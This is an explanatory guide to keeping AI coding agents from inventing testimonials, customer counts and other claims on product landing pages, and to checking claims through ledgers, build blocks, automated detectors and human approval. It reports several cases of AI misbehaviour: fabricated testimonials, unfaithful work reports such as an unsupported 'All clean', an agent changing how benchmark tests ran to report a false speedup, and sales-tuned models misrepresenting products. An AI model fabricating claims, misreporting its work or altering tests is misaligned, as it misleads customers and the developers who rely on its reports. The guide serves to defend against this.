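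A ban may also be too narrow. 0x41414141's list would not clearly cover "SOC 2 compliant" or an "Open now" badge on a dead form. A general rule against unsourced claims covers both, but the agent must still decide what counts as a source. General rules can also fail. Kalai and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to answer only if it knew, and it invented three birthdays. It is safer to include the general rule and name the most likely inventions.

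The instruction has to reach whichever agent writes the page. If a coordinating agent passes on only "build the testimonials section", its sub-agent isn't told that the product has no users. Many coding agents read a standing instruction file in the repository at the start of each session, so the developer can put the instruction there instead of relying on one agent to brief another.

### A file of approved facts

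A ban covers only what the agent should leave out, and the agent still needs something to write. The developer can supply a short file of facts and allow only claims about the product that come from that file or the code. This file is the claim ledger described earlier, except that the developer writes it before the page exists.

In a similar task, El and Zou gave their models a source text, such as a product description, and told them to stay faithful to it. The models sometimes strayed from it even before any training on audience reactions.

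| Text | What GPT-4o looked for | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch from a product description | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 2.28% |
| Campaign speech from a biography | A number not in the source | 5.70% | 5.08% |
| Social media post from a news article | A number not in the source | 1.66% | 7.78% |

These rates are low compared with those in the shop, which suggests that a source text and an instruction are a reasonable starting point. But the experiment had no comparison group without them, so it can't show how much they reduced invention. Some flagged numbers may also have been harmless, because a correct sum of two figures in a biography would be flagged as not in the source.

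Misrepresentation in sales pitches rose after models were trained on buyers' choices, even when the prompt included the same instruction to be honest. A developer who uses a model tuned to sell should therefore rely less on that instruction.

An approved-facts file can also contain false claims. If the agent compiles the file from the repository and picks up "10,000+ teams" from test data, the invented number becomes an approved one, so the developer has to write the entries or check each of them. Entries can also go out of date, as a count of 42 tests may be wrong after the next change. For numbers that come from the code, such as Mayasura's 16 templates, a script can update the page automatically.

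An agent can exaggerate even when the file is correct. It can turn "42 tests pass" into "thoroughly tested" and then into "reliable enough for any business", with each version sounding like a fair summary of the one before. Including approved wording in the file helps, because the agent can copy a sentence such as "All 42 automated tests pass" and has less need to interpret it.

### Placeholders and missing sections

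A placeholder helps when a fact exists but the agent doesn't have it. For example, if a trial user has sent the developer a kind email that the agent hasn't seen, the agent can write [CUSTOMER QUOTE NEEDED] where the quotation should go. This gives the model something to put in the field other than a plausible invented customer. The capitals and brackets make the gap obvious to a reader and easy to find with a text search.

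A good placeholder, such as "[NUMBER] teams", contains nothing that a visitor could believe if the page were published by mistake. Adding a note in the code doesn't make "10,000+ teams" a safe placeholder. The main danger comes later, when the developer asks the agent to "finish the page" and it replaces a placeholder with an invented quotation. The standing instructions should therefore require a person to supply the missing text, or at least a source for it.

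Labels are useful when a number exists but the evidence for it is weak. On Mayasura, 0x41414141 marked performance scores as "Estimated" because they came from a development computer, not the live site. This label was honest because the scores had been measured. Putting it beside an invented customer count would only make the invention look more careful.

If the fact doesn't exist, it is better to leave out the section than to use a placeholder. Nobody can fill in [CUSTOMER QUOTE NEEDED] for a tool without users, and whoever works on the page next will be tempted to invent a quote. Mayasura's final page had no testimonials. It described six features that were in the code, explained in three steps how the platform worked, and showed real screenshots of the templates. An FAQ replaced the comparison with unnamed competitors and addressed whether the tool was ready for production use. The answer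 gave the version number and said the tool suited people who were comfortable running and maintaining it themselves.

Leaving things out can also mislead. Visitors may assume that a product with a polished page has customers, even if the page doesn't mention any. A line such as "First release" corrects that impression without dwelling on what the product lacks.

### Asking for a source for every claim

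The developer can also ask the agent to finish by listing the claims it could not source. The developer can then check the few lines that most need it without rereading the whole page. However, the list is a work report, and more than a third of the reports that Yang and colleagues checked contained an unfaithful claim. The agent may also leave out a line like "Trusted by 10,000+ teams" if it treats it as a standard part of a web page.

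Asking the agent to list every factual claim on the page with its source works better than asking only for the unsourced ones. When the list covers only unsourced claims, the developer can't tell whether a missing claim is well supported or was overlooked. A full list can be compared with the page to find omissions, such as a customer count that appears on the page but not in the list. The sources should be specific enough to look up, such as a file and line number, because an agent could write "based on the repository" beside any invented claim.

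Asking the agent to give a source for each claim may also improve the draft, because the agent may then leave out an invented person such as Sarah Chen. It could instead make up a source, so someone still has to open a few of the sources it gives.

### An instruction for the invoicing page

For the invoicing tool, the developer could combine these methods in one short prompt:

> Build a landing page for this invoicing tool. It is a first release with one maintainer and no customers. Take every factual claim from FACTS.md or the code, and run the tests before you mention them. Do not write testimonials, customer counts, logos, ratings, uptime figures or certifications. If a fact exists but you don't have it, insert a marker such as [SUPPORT EMAIL NEEDED]. If it doesn't exist, leave out the section that would need it. When you finish, list every factual claim on the page with the file and line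 that support it.

The page that should result is short:

> You can create an invoice and send it to your client. This is a first release, built and maintained by one person. All 42 automated tests passed on 5 December 2026, and you can read them in the repository. Recurring invoices are planned but not available yet. You can send questions to [SUPPORT EMAIL NEEDED].

The headline can stay because it is puffery, and nothing near it makes it seem better supported than it is. The new page omits Sarah Chen and the old claims about teams, uptime and an audit. Passing tests don't prove that the tool is reliable, so the page reports the result and lets readers look at the tests. The developer still has to supply an email address, but if the page goes live without one, visitors will see an unfinished page rather than a false claim.

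### Training models to leave a blank

Instructions put the work on each developer, many of whom will never write them. AI companies could reach everyone by changing what training rewards.

One approach is to ask for feedback later. In the simulated shop, Liang and colleagues found that training served customers better when they gave a preference after learning how their purchase had turned out. The method is harder to apply to a landing page, because the feedback comes from the developer rather than from the visitor who is misled, while in the shop the misled customer gave the feedback. If Sarah Chen brings in more sign-ups, a developer who waits a month to rate the page may like it even more. The delayed feedback would have to come from people who bought the tool because of the page, or at least from raters who had seen the product's customer records.

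Another approach is to train models to confess. In 2025, OpenAI tested this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, which followed its answer with a separate account of whether it had obeyed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, so admitting a shortcut did not lower the answer's score. A coding agent trained this way might make up testimonials for a page and then admit it. The confession wouldn't prevent the invention, but it would give the developer a chance to delete the testimonials, provided the model recognized that it had invented them.

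Developers could also reward accuracy directly. In the earlier example of a grader that gives one point per standard section, a page with invented testimonials earned five points and an honest page earned four. Suppose the grader also has the product's records and deducts two points for each claim they contradict or don't support. A single invented testimonial would then lower the first page's score to three, below the honest page's four. Researchers could create thousands of imaginary products with complete records, including many with no customers. They would also need to reward specific claims that the records support, or the model might learn to avoid the penalty by writing only puffery.

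El and Zou suggest using automatic detectors during training to suppress misleading text, but warn that no single detector can catch every kind. Their own detector missed two of the ten sample sales pitches that people considered misrepresentations. A model trained against that detector could learn to satisfy it by writing more of what it misses, without becoming more honest.

Companies can also restrict who trains a model to sell. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected their job on election content but accepted their job on sales. Simulated buyers then chose the trained model's pitches over the original model's up to about 58% of the time. El and Zou did not report how often this model misrepresented products, so there is no evidence that accepting the job caused harm. But a business could tune a commercial model for persuasion without the scrutiny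 that political content received.

### Do honest pages sell less?

A founder may object that the honest invoicing page will lose to a competitor that falsely claims 10,000 customers. This could well be true. People buy fake reviews because they expect them to work, and a cautious buyer can't learn from the honest page who else uses the tool.

The evidence for a general conflict between honesty and sales is weaker. The sales-trained model that real people preferred in El and Zou's test rarely misrepresented products, so most of its advantage probably came from things an honest page can also use, such as better emphasis or clearer writing. A proper test would show visitors the same page with and without invented testimonials, then count sign-ups and, a few months later, cancellations.

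The threat of a fine won't persuade every founder either. Suppose the fake testimonial attracts ten extra customers who each pay $20 a month, or $2,400 in a year. Even at the maximum penalty of $53,088 for one violation, the founder would come out ahead on average that year if the chance of being fined were below about 4.5%. For a tiny invoicing tool, the chance is probably much lower. This leaves out refunds, competitors' lawsuits and the damage if customers find out, as Reddit users did with Lee's photo app. It also leaves out the customers' own losses, which the founder doesn't pay for.

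The developer of a new product can get real testimonials fairly cheaply by giving the tool to five freelancers for a month and asking what they thought. The site can then quote anyone who agrees, with a note that they used the tool for free. A quotation like "It saved me some time on Fridays" might be less impressive than an 80% cut in billing time, but a buyer could contact the person who said it.

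## How can claims be checked before a page is published?

Good instructions make invented claims less likely, but some will still get into a draft. A release check catches them by treating every factual claim as unsupported until someone attaches evidence. The developer or a tool lists the claims on the page, decides what evidence each one needs, finds it, and compares it with the claim's exact wording. The page stays unpublished until someone has corrected or removed every claim that fails.

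This is simpler than ordinary fact-checking because nobody has to prove a claim false. It also fits the legal duty to have evidence for a claim before publishing it.

### Finding every claim

Claims can appear in images and metadata as well as in the text. A row of company logos implies that those companies are customers. Metadata includes the description that appears when someone shares a link, and the markup for search engines where Ennes put an invented rating. Sample data can become a claim if the homepage counts test accounts as users. The list should therefore come from the finished page as a browser displays it and from the files behind it.

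Suppose the first draft of the invoicing page contains three more invented claims that are easy to overlook. An image shows the logos of six companies, the search markup gives a rating of 4.8 from 212 reviews, and the feature list includes recurring invoices, which the tool can't send yet.

Some sentences contain several claims that need to be checked separately. Sarah Chen's testimonial contains three: that she is a customer, that she said these words, and that the tool cut her billing time by 80%. An account in her name would support only the first.

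### Matching claims with evidence

The next step is to classify each claim by what could verify it: the code, an outside record, a particular person, or nothing. This also shows which claims outsiders will have to take on trust. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims that 12 AI developers had made about their models in public documents, and could verify only 21% of them directly from what the developers had released. The developers may have good private evidence for the rest, so a claim that outsiders can't verify isn't necessarily fabricated.

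For the invoicing page, the claim ledger would look like this.

| Claim | Where it appears | Evidence needed | Evidence found | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "42 passing tests" | README | Test log for this version | Complete log | Keep |
| "Trusted by 10,000+ teams" | Headline | Account records | None | Remove |
| "99.99% uptime" | Headline | Logs of the running service | None | Remove |
| "SOC 2 compliant" | Footer | Auditor's report | None | Remove |
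| Sarah Chen is a customer and said this | Testimonial | Her account, message and permission | None | Remove |
| She "cut billing time by 80%" | Testimonial | Her figures from before and after | None | Remove |
| Six companies use the tool | Logo image | Their accounts and permission | None | Remove |
| Rated 4.8 in 212 reviews | Search markup | The reviews | None | Remove |
| The tool sends recurring invoices | Feature list | A passing test of that feature | No such feature | Change to "planned" |

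Each row should also record who checked the claim and when. "The most delightful invoicing" needs only a note that someone judged it to be puffery.

The hardest step is deciding whether the evidence supports a claim's exact wording. A claim can cite a real log and still go well beyond what the log shows. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which an agent ran a tool that checks code for errors and kept only the line reporting that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent then announced "All clean." The line showed that the check had run but not whether it had found errors, and a later check found a formatting error. A reviewer needs to ask what the tool tested, under what conditions, and on which version.

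When an agent produces the evidence for a claim, that evidence should be checked too. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, a programmer describes leaving an agent to work for a month on a program that searches text for patterns. The agent reported that the program was 1.4 times as fast as a leading rival on a standard set of tests. But it had changed the way the tests ran, and when the programmer corrected this, the program was 1.5 times slower. It was slower still on a separate set of tests that the agent had not been working towards. The programmer wrote the post quickly and warns that its numbers may contain errors, but the example still shows that a ledger entry for "1.4x faster" could match the number in a real log and be wrong. Someone should therefore rerun important measurements with tests that the agent can't edit, and record the method next to the result.

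### Blocking publication

Most websites go through a build pipeline, a series of automatic steps that turns the source files into the live site. The developer can add a step that stops the process when the ledger is incomplete:

```
for each claim in extract_claims(page, images, metadata, sample_data):
    entry = ledger.find(claim.exact_wording)
    if entry is missing:                        block
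    if entry.evidence is missing:               block
    if entry is out of date for this version:   block
    if entry.approved_by is not a person:       block

if nothing was blocked: publish
```

For puffery, the evidence field can contain "none needed". The rule checks for the exact wording because a small edit can change what a claim means. If an agent changes "All 42 automated tests pass" to "Thoroughly tested", the new phrase has no entry, so the build stops.

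The rule can confirm that evidence exists, but a person still has to judge whether it supports the claim. The agent that writes the page shouldn't be able to edit the approvals or the rule, because filling in the missing fields might be the easiest way to finish a blocked task.

The first line is a bigger weakness, because a claim that the extraction tool misses will never reach the ledger. On a small site, it is safer to compare the whole page with the last approved version and require approval for every new or changed sentence and image, so that the developer doesn't depend on a tool to recognize claims.

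### What a text search can find

The easiest way to find likely inventions is to search the files for typical phrases. This takes seconds and would have flagged much of the invoicing page, but it can miss a claim if the wording or format is slightly different.

| Search for | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers followed by "+" or "%" | "10,000+ teams", "99.99% uptime" | "Ten thousand teams", "9,847 teams" |
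| "Trusted by" or "loved by" | The usual line about customers | "Teams everywhere bill with us", a row of logos |
| "Compliant" or "certified" | "SOC 2 compliant" | An image of a security badge |
| Names that models often invent | Sarah Chen, Elena Vasquez | Any less common name |
| Web addresses of placeholder photo services | A portrait loaded from randomuser.me | The same portrait saved as "sarah.jpg" |

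A reverse image search might find the saved portrait elsewhere on the web, but it is unlikely to find a face that an AI tool generated for this page. It also can't detect false claims in ordinary phrases, like the "Open now" badge on Tran's site or the line about recurring invoices.

Searches also flag true claims, since a real customer may be called Sarah Chen and a real count may be a round number. A match is therefore a reason to look for evidence. Pages with no matches still need a check.

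### Automatic checks of work reports

Language models can compare a claim with its evidence even when the wording is unusual. The best results so far come from checking work reports. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to find the checkable claims in a coding agent's report and compare each one with the preceding conversation and tool records. It looks in particular for the kinds of error the researchers had found in earlier cases, such as overstated success, then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence for its decision.

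The researchers compared it with a plain prompt that asked the same model, with access to the same records, to find any unfaithful claims. They ran both on 419 reports and could score 2,356 claims from 409 of them.

| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
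| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a detector can't score well by flagging everything or only the most obvious errors. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, which gives unfaithful claims half the weight even though they are much rarer. Accuracy would be misleading here because about four-fifths of the claims were faithful, so a program that never flagged anything would still be about 80% accurate.

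For a release check, recall on unfaithful claims matters more than the headline figure of 93%. FaithDetector missed about 13 of every 100 unfaithful claims, while the plain prompt, which is probably similar to what many developers would use, missed about 40.

FaithDetector also raised some false alarms. One report stated that an installation command had created a particular file, as that command normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, but the researchers accepted it. They recommend using such tools to support human review, not to replace it.

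The session log records most of an agent's own work but usually nothing about customers or audits, so it is less useful for checking web copy. A release check can still block a claim that has no evidence, but only if the tool detects the claim. A logo or a vague boast is harder to detect than a sentence reporting that the tests passed.

### Comparing documentation with code

Claims about what software contains or does are easier to check automatically, because they can be compared with the code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) studied context files, which tell coding agents how a project is organized. The study checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders are, taken from 3,346 open-source projects, and 184 rules about which parts of the code may use which other parts.

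Their program could not find 5.3% of the files and folders. Ghimire reviewed a sample of 180 of these and found that only 76 (42%) were real errors. The rest included examples, placeholders and files that the software creates later. The researchers estimate that about 2.2% of the statements were wrong.

The rules were much less reliable. Review confirmed that the code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day they were written. In one project, the team was removing a software library and had a rule banning it, but the code still used it in 132 places. Such a rule describes the software the team wants, as the line about recurring invoices does. The program also missed violations of five rules in a sample of 40 that had passed.

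These results don't indicate how often landing pages are wrong, because lists of folders aren't written to persuade customers. But the method would transfer well to landing pages. A language model turned each written rule into a precise test, and Ghimire reviewed every test. An ordinary program then compared the tests with the code, so the model helped interpret the rules but didn't judge whether they were true.

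*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) goes further by running the software. It has a model write tests from a function's description, then runs them on the code. A failed test could mean that either the description or the test is wrong, so the model also writes new code from the same description. The tool reports a problem only if the old code fails a test that the new code passes. If a page falsely claimed that a product could send recurring invoices, a generated test would fail on the real product and pass on a version built to match the feature list, which would expose the false claim. *CASCADE* is designed for descriptions of single functions, so a developer would have to adapt it for a whole product.

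This caution about false alarms is sensible, because developers tend to abandon tools that waste their time. *DocPrism* (2025) reports that language models with standard prompts flagged 90% to 97% of functions as inconsistent with their documentation, which would leave developers checking nearly everything by hand. A more structured method reduced the rate to between 14% and 19%.

### A checker for advertisements

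The closest test on marketing text comes from Amazon. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes search advertisements from current product data. Simple rules reject advertisements that contain words such as "sale" or "discount". A language model then compares the rest with the product data and scores them for relevance and for whether they are too narrow or too vague.

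People also reviewed 150,000 of the advertisements, and the system agreed with them 89.57% of the time, though this result looks weaker when broken down.

| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| System accepted | 88.31% | 1.53% |
| System rejected | 8.90% | 1.26% |

People rejected only 2.79% of the advertisements, and the system accepted more than half of those. A checker that accepted every advertisement would have matched people's decisions 97.21% of the time. The match rate is therefore a poor measure when bad text is rare, and the share of bad claims a checker catches is a better basis for choosing one.

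With Liu and colleagues' strictest settings, the system let through fewer bad advertisements (0.97% of the total) but also rejected more than a third that people had accepted (35.27%). When the researchers rechecked a sample of the human reviewers' rejections, 29% were mistakes, so some of the system's apparent misses may have been correct.

Only about 14% of the rejections were for "over claim", meaning exaggeration beyond what is reasonable or substantiated, while far more were for irrelevance. The overall figures therefore measure how well the system judged advertisements in general and are weak evidence of how well it detects invented facts. This kind of product data also contains nothing about a software company's customers or audits.

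### How many claims slip through

Even a good checker is likely to miss something on a page with many inventions. The first draft of the invoicing page has eight unsupported claims. If a checker independently catches 90% of such claims, the chance that it catches all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%.

The result depends heavily on how good the checker is.

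| Share of unsupported claims the checker catches | Chance that at least one of eight survives |
|---|---|
| 59.7% (the plain prompt's rate on work reports) | 98% |
| 87.0% (FaithDetector's rate on work reports) | 67% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

The calculation assumes that missing one claim doesn't make the checker more likely to miss another. In practice, misses probably come in groups. For example, a checker that can't read images will miss both the logos and a security badge. Grouping makes it less likely that the checker misses at least one claim, but when it does, it tends to miss more of them. The average number of missed claims is 0.8 either way.

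Preventing invented claims in the draft also makes the check more likely to catch everything. If a draft had two unsupported claims instead of eight, the same 90% checker would miss at least one 19% of the time.

### Why a second model helps less than expected

A second model can also check the page to catch more unsupported claims. If it too catches 90% of them and its mistakes are independent of the first model's, both will miss only 1%. The chance that any of the eight goes undetected then falls from 57% to about 8%.

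But models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to asking whether evidence supports a claim. Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

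With that correlation, two checkers that each miss 10% of claims would both miss

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.39 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 4.5%

of them, and the chance that at least one of eight survives would be about 31%. The second model still helps, but the risk is about four times what the simple arithmetic promises.

Adding more models brings little further improvement. Kohli calculates that the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. People also disagreed about many of the sentence pairs, which makes the task harder than checking whether a customer exists. But the models' errors also overlapped heavily on the pairs that people found easy.

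It is less clear whether choosing models from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made considerably more similar errors when they shared a developer, and also when they were more accurate. In Kohli's experiment, sharing a developer made only a small difference, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies.

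A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but correct models were often outvoted. A release check is safer if a person reviews every claim that any checker objects to.

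Reviewing every claim that either of two automatic checkers flags takes a person more work than reviewing only the claims that both flag. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) applied two checkers to 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%. At least one checker flagged 31.1% of the claims, and both flagged 8.7%.

Adding a different kind of check is usually better. Counting the paying accounts with a query, or calling the customer named in a testimonial, can catch mistakes that a language model would miss.

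### Why a quick read is not enough

Many developers will rely on reading the page before they publish it, but the experiments in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* show that this may help little with testimonials. In the first, 288 adults in the United Kingdom judged whether each of 50 product reviews was real or AI-generated. They were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance.

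Participants identified 35.8% of the fake reviews as fake, but they also called 34.2% of the real ones fake, so a reader's suspicion was almost no help in telling the two apart. They rated their confidence at 67 out of 100 on average, but those who were more confident or took longer were not noticeably more accurate.

Seven language models, including the one that had written the fake reviews, did no better when they judged the same reviews in the second experiment. None was right more than half the time, and together they identified about 9% of the fakes. These models date from early 2025, so newer ones may perform better.

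People and models were also misled in different ways. People tended to distrust very positive reviews, even genuine ones, while models tended to trust long, detailed text. Sarah Chen's precise figure might therefore make a human reader suspicious and reassure a model, but neither reaction is evidence about whether she exists.

The experiment was a hard test in some respects, because the researchers had told the model to imitate ordinary shoppers, including their spelling mistakes, and the participants knew nothing about the customers. The owner of the invoicing tool could reject Sarah Chen's testimonial at once, but the owner of a product with 3,000 customers would have to look up the name. Similarly, the researchers consider review sites open to mass fraud unless the sites verify purchases.

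### What the approver needs to see

The final decision should belong to a named person who can refuse to publish. That person needs to see each claim next to its evidence, in the exact words and images that visitors will see. If an agent just shows them a finished page and asks "Ready to publish?", they will mostly judge how the page looks.

The person approving the page should have the original record as evidence, or a link to it, because the agent's summary of a log could be as inaccurate as the claim. For a testimonial, the approver should be able to open the customer's message and account. For a performance figure, they should see the method, the date and the version tested. The approver also needs a list of any questions the check left unresolved and all changes since the last approval.

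Each claim should be approved by someone who has evidence for it. A freelancer can confirm that the invoicing tool passes its tests, but only the client knows whether Sarah Chen is a customer. If a page makes both kinds of claim, each of them should approve their own part. A lone maintainer has to approve both, and the ledger is then useful mainly because it makes them open each record instead of relying on memory.

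### Checking again after changes

Approval should expire when the facts behind a claim might have changed. The lawyers Lustigman and Greenbaum (2026) warn in *Substantiate Your AI Claims Before They Become AI-Washing Challenges* that an accurate claim about an AI product may stop being true when the product's models, data or outside services change. They also advise companies not to use a supplier's marketing material as evidence. If the invoicing tool copies "99.99% uptime" from its hosting company's website, the figure describes someone else's service and may also be out of date.

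The best time to recheck a claim about code is when the code changes. In the context files that Ghimire and Damian studied, projects eventually fixed 61% of the statements that had become outdated, mostly in the same change that moved or deleted the file the statement referred to. Statements still uncorrected at the end of the study had been wrong for a median of 59 days. But slightly more than half of all the real errors had been there from the beginning, so rechecking can't replace a check before the first release.

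*READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) shows that such rechecks can be cheap. The tool it describes checks each change to a project and raises an alert when the documentation contradicts the code or an outside source, such as another program the project uses. On 6,000 changes to six popular projects, it found 244 real errors, and 75% of its alerts were correct. On average, checking a change cost less than a cent and took less than a minute. The researchers did not measure how many errors the tool missed. Because it only detects contradictions, it could miss an invented claim such as "Trusted by 10,000+ teams" if the repository contains no customer count.

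Claims about customers and audits need a date instead, because a customer can leave or an audit report can become too old without any change in the code.

### Cost and lighter checks

For most pages, checking claims mainly takes the approver's time. Liu and colleagues estimate that their automatic system was 200 times cheaper and 42 times faster than human review, which matters to a company with millions of advertisements. But a small landing page has perhaps ten claims. If each takes three minutes to check, the page takes half an hour, compared with two and a quarter hours for the Mayasura clean-up. Finding evidence for a claim can take far longer, but an invented claim has no evidence to find and can be deleted in seconds.

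The developer can match the effort of checking to the harm a false claim could do. A full check would be excessive for a spelling correction or a hobby project.

| What is being published | Reasonable check |
|---|---|
| A change to layout or spelling | Confirm that no claim has changed |
| README for a small free project | Text search, run the tests, and try each listed feature |
| Landing page for a product on sale | Full ledger and a named approver |
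| Claims about health, money or security | Full ledger and a second approver who knows the subject |

How thoroughly a claim is checked should depend more on the type of claim than on the type of page. A hobby project that advertises a security audit needs to have the audit report, because someone may trust the software with private data. Testimonials, customer counts and certifications should always get the full check, even on a page that otherwise needs almost none. They are easy to invent and hard for readers to verify, and a small project usually has so few that checking them all takes only minutes.
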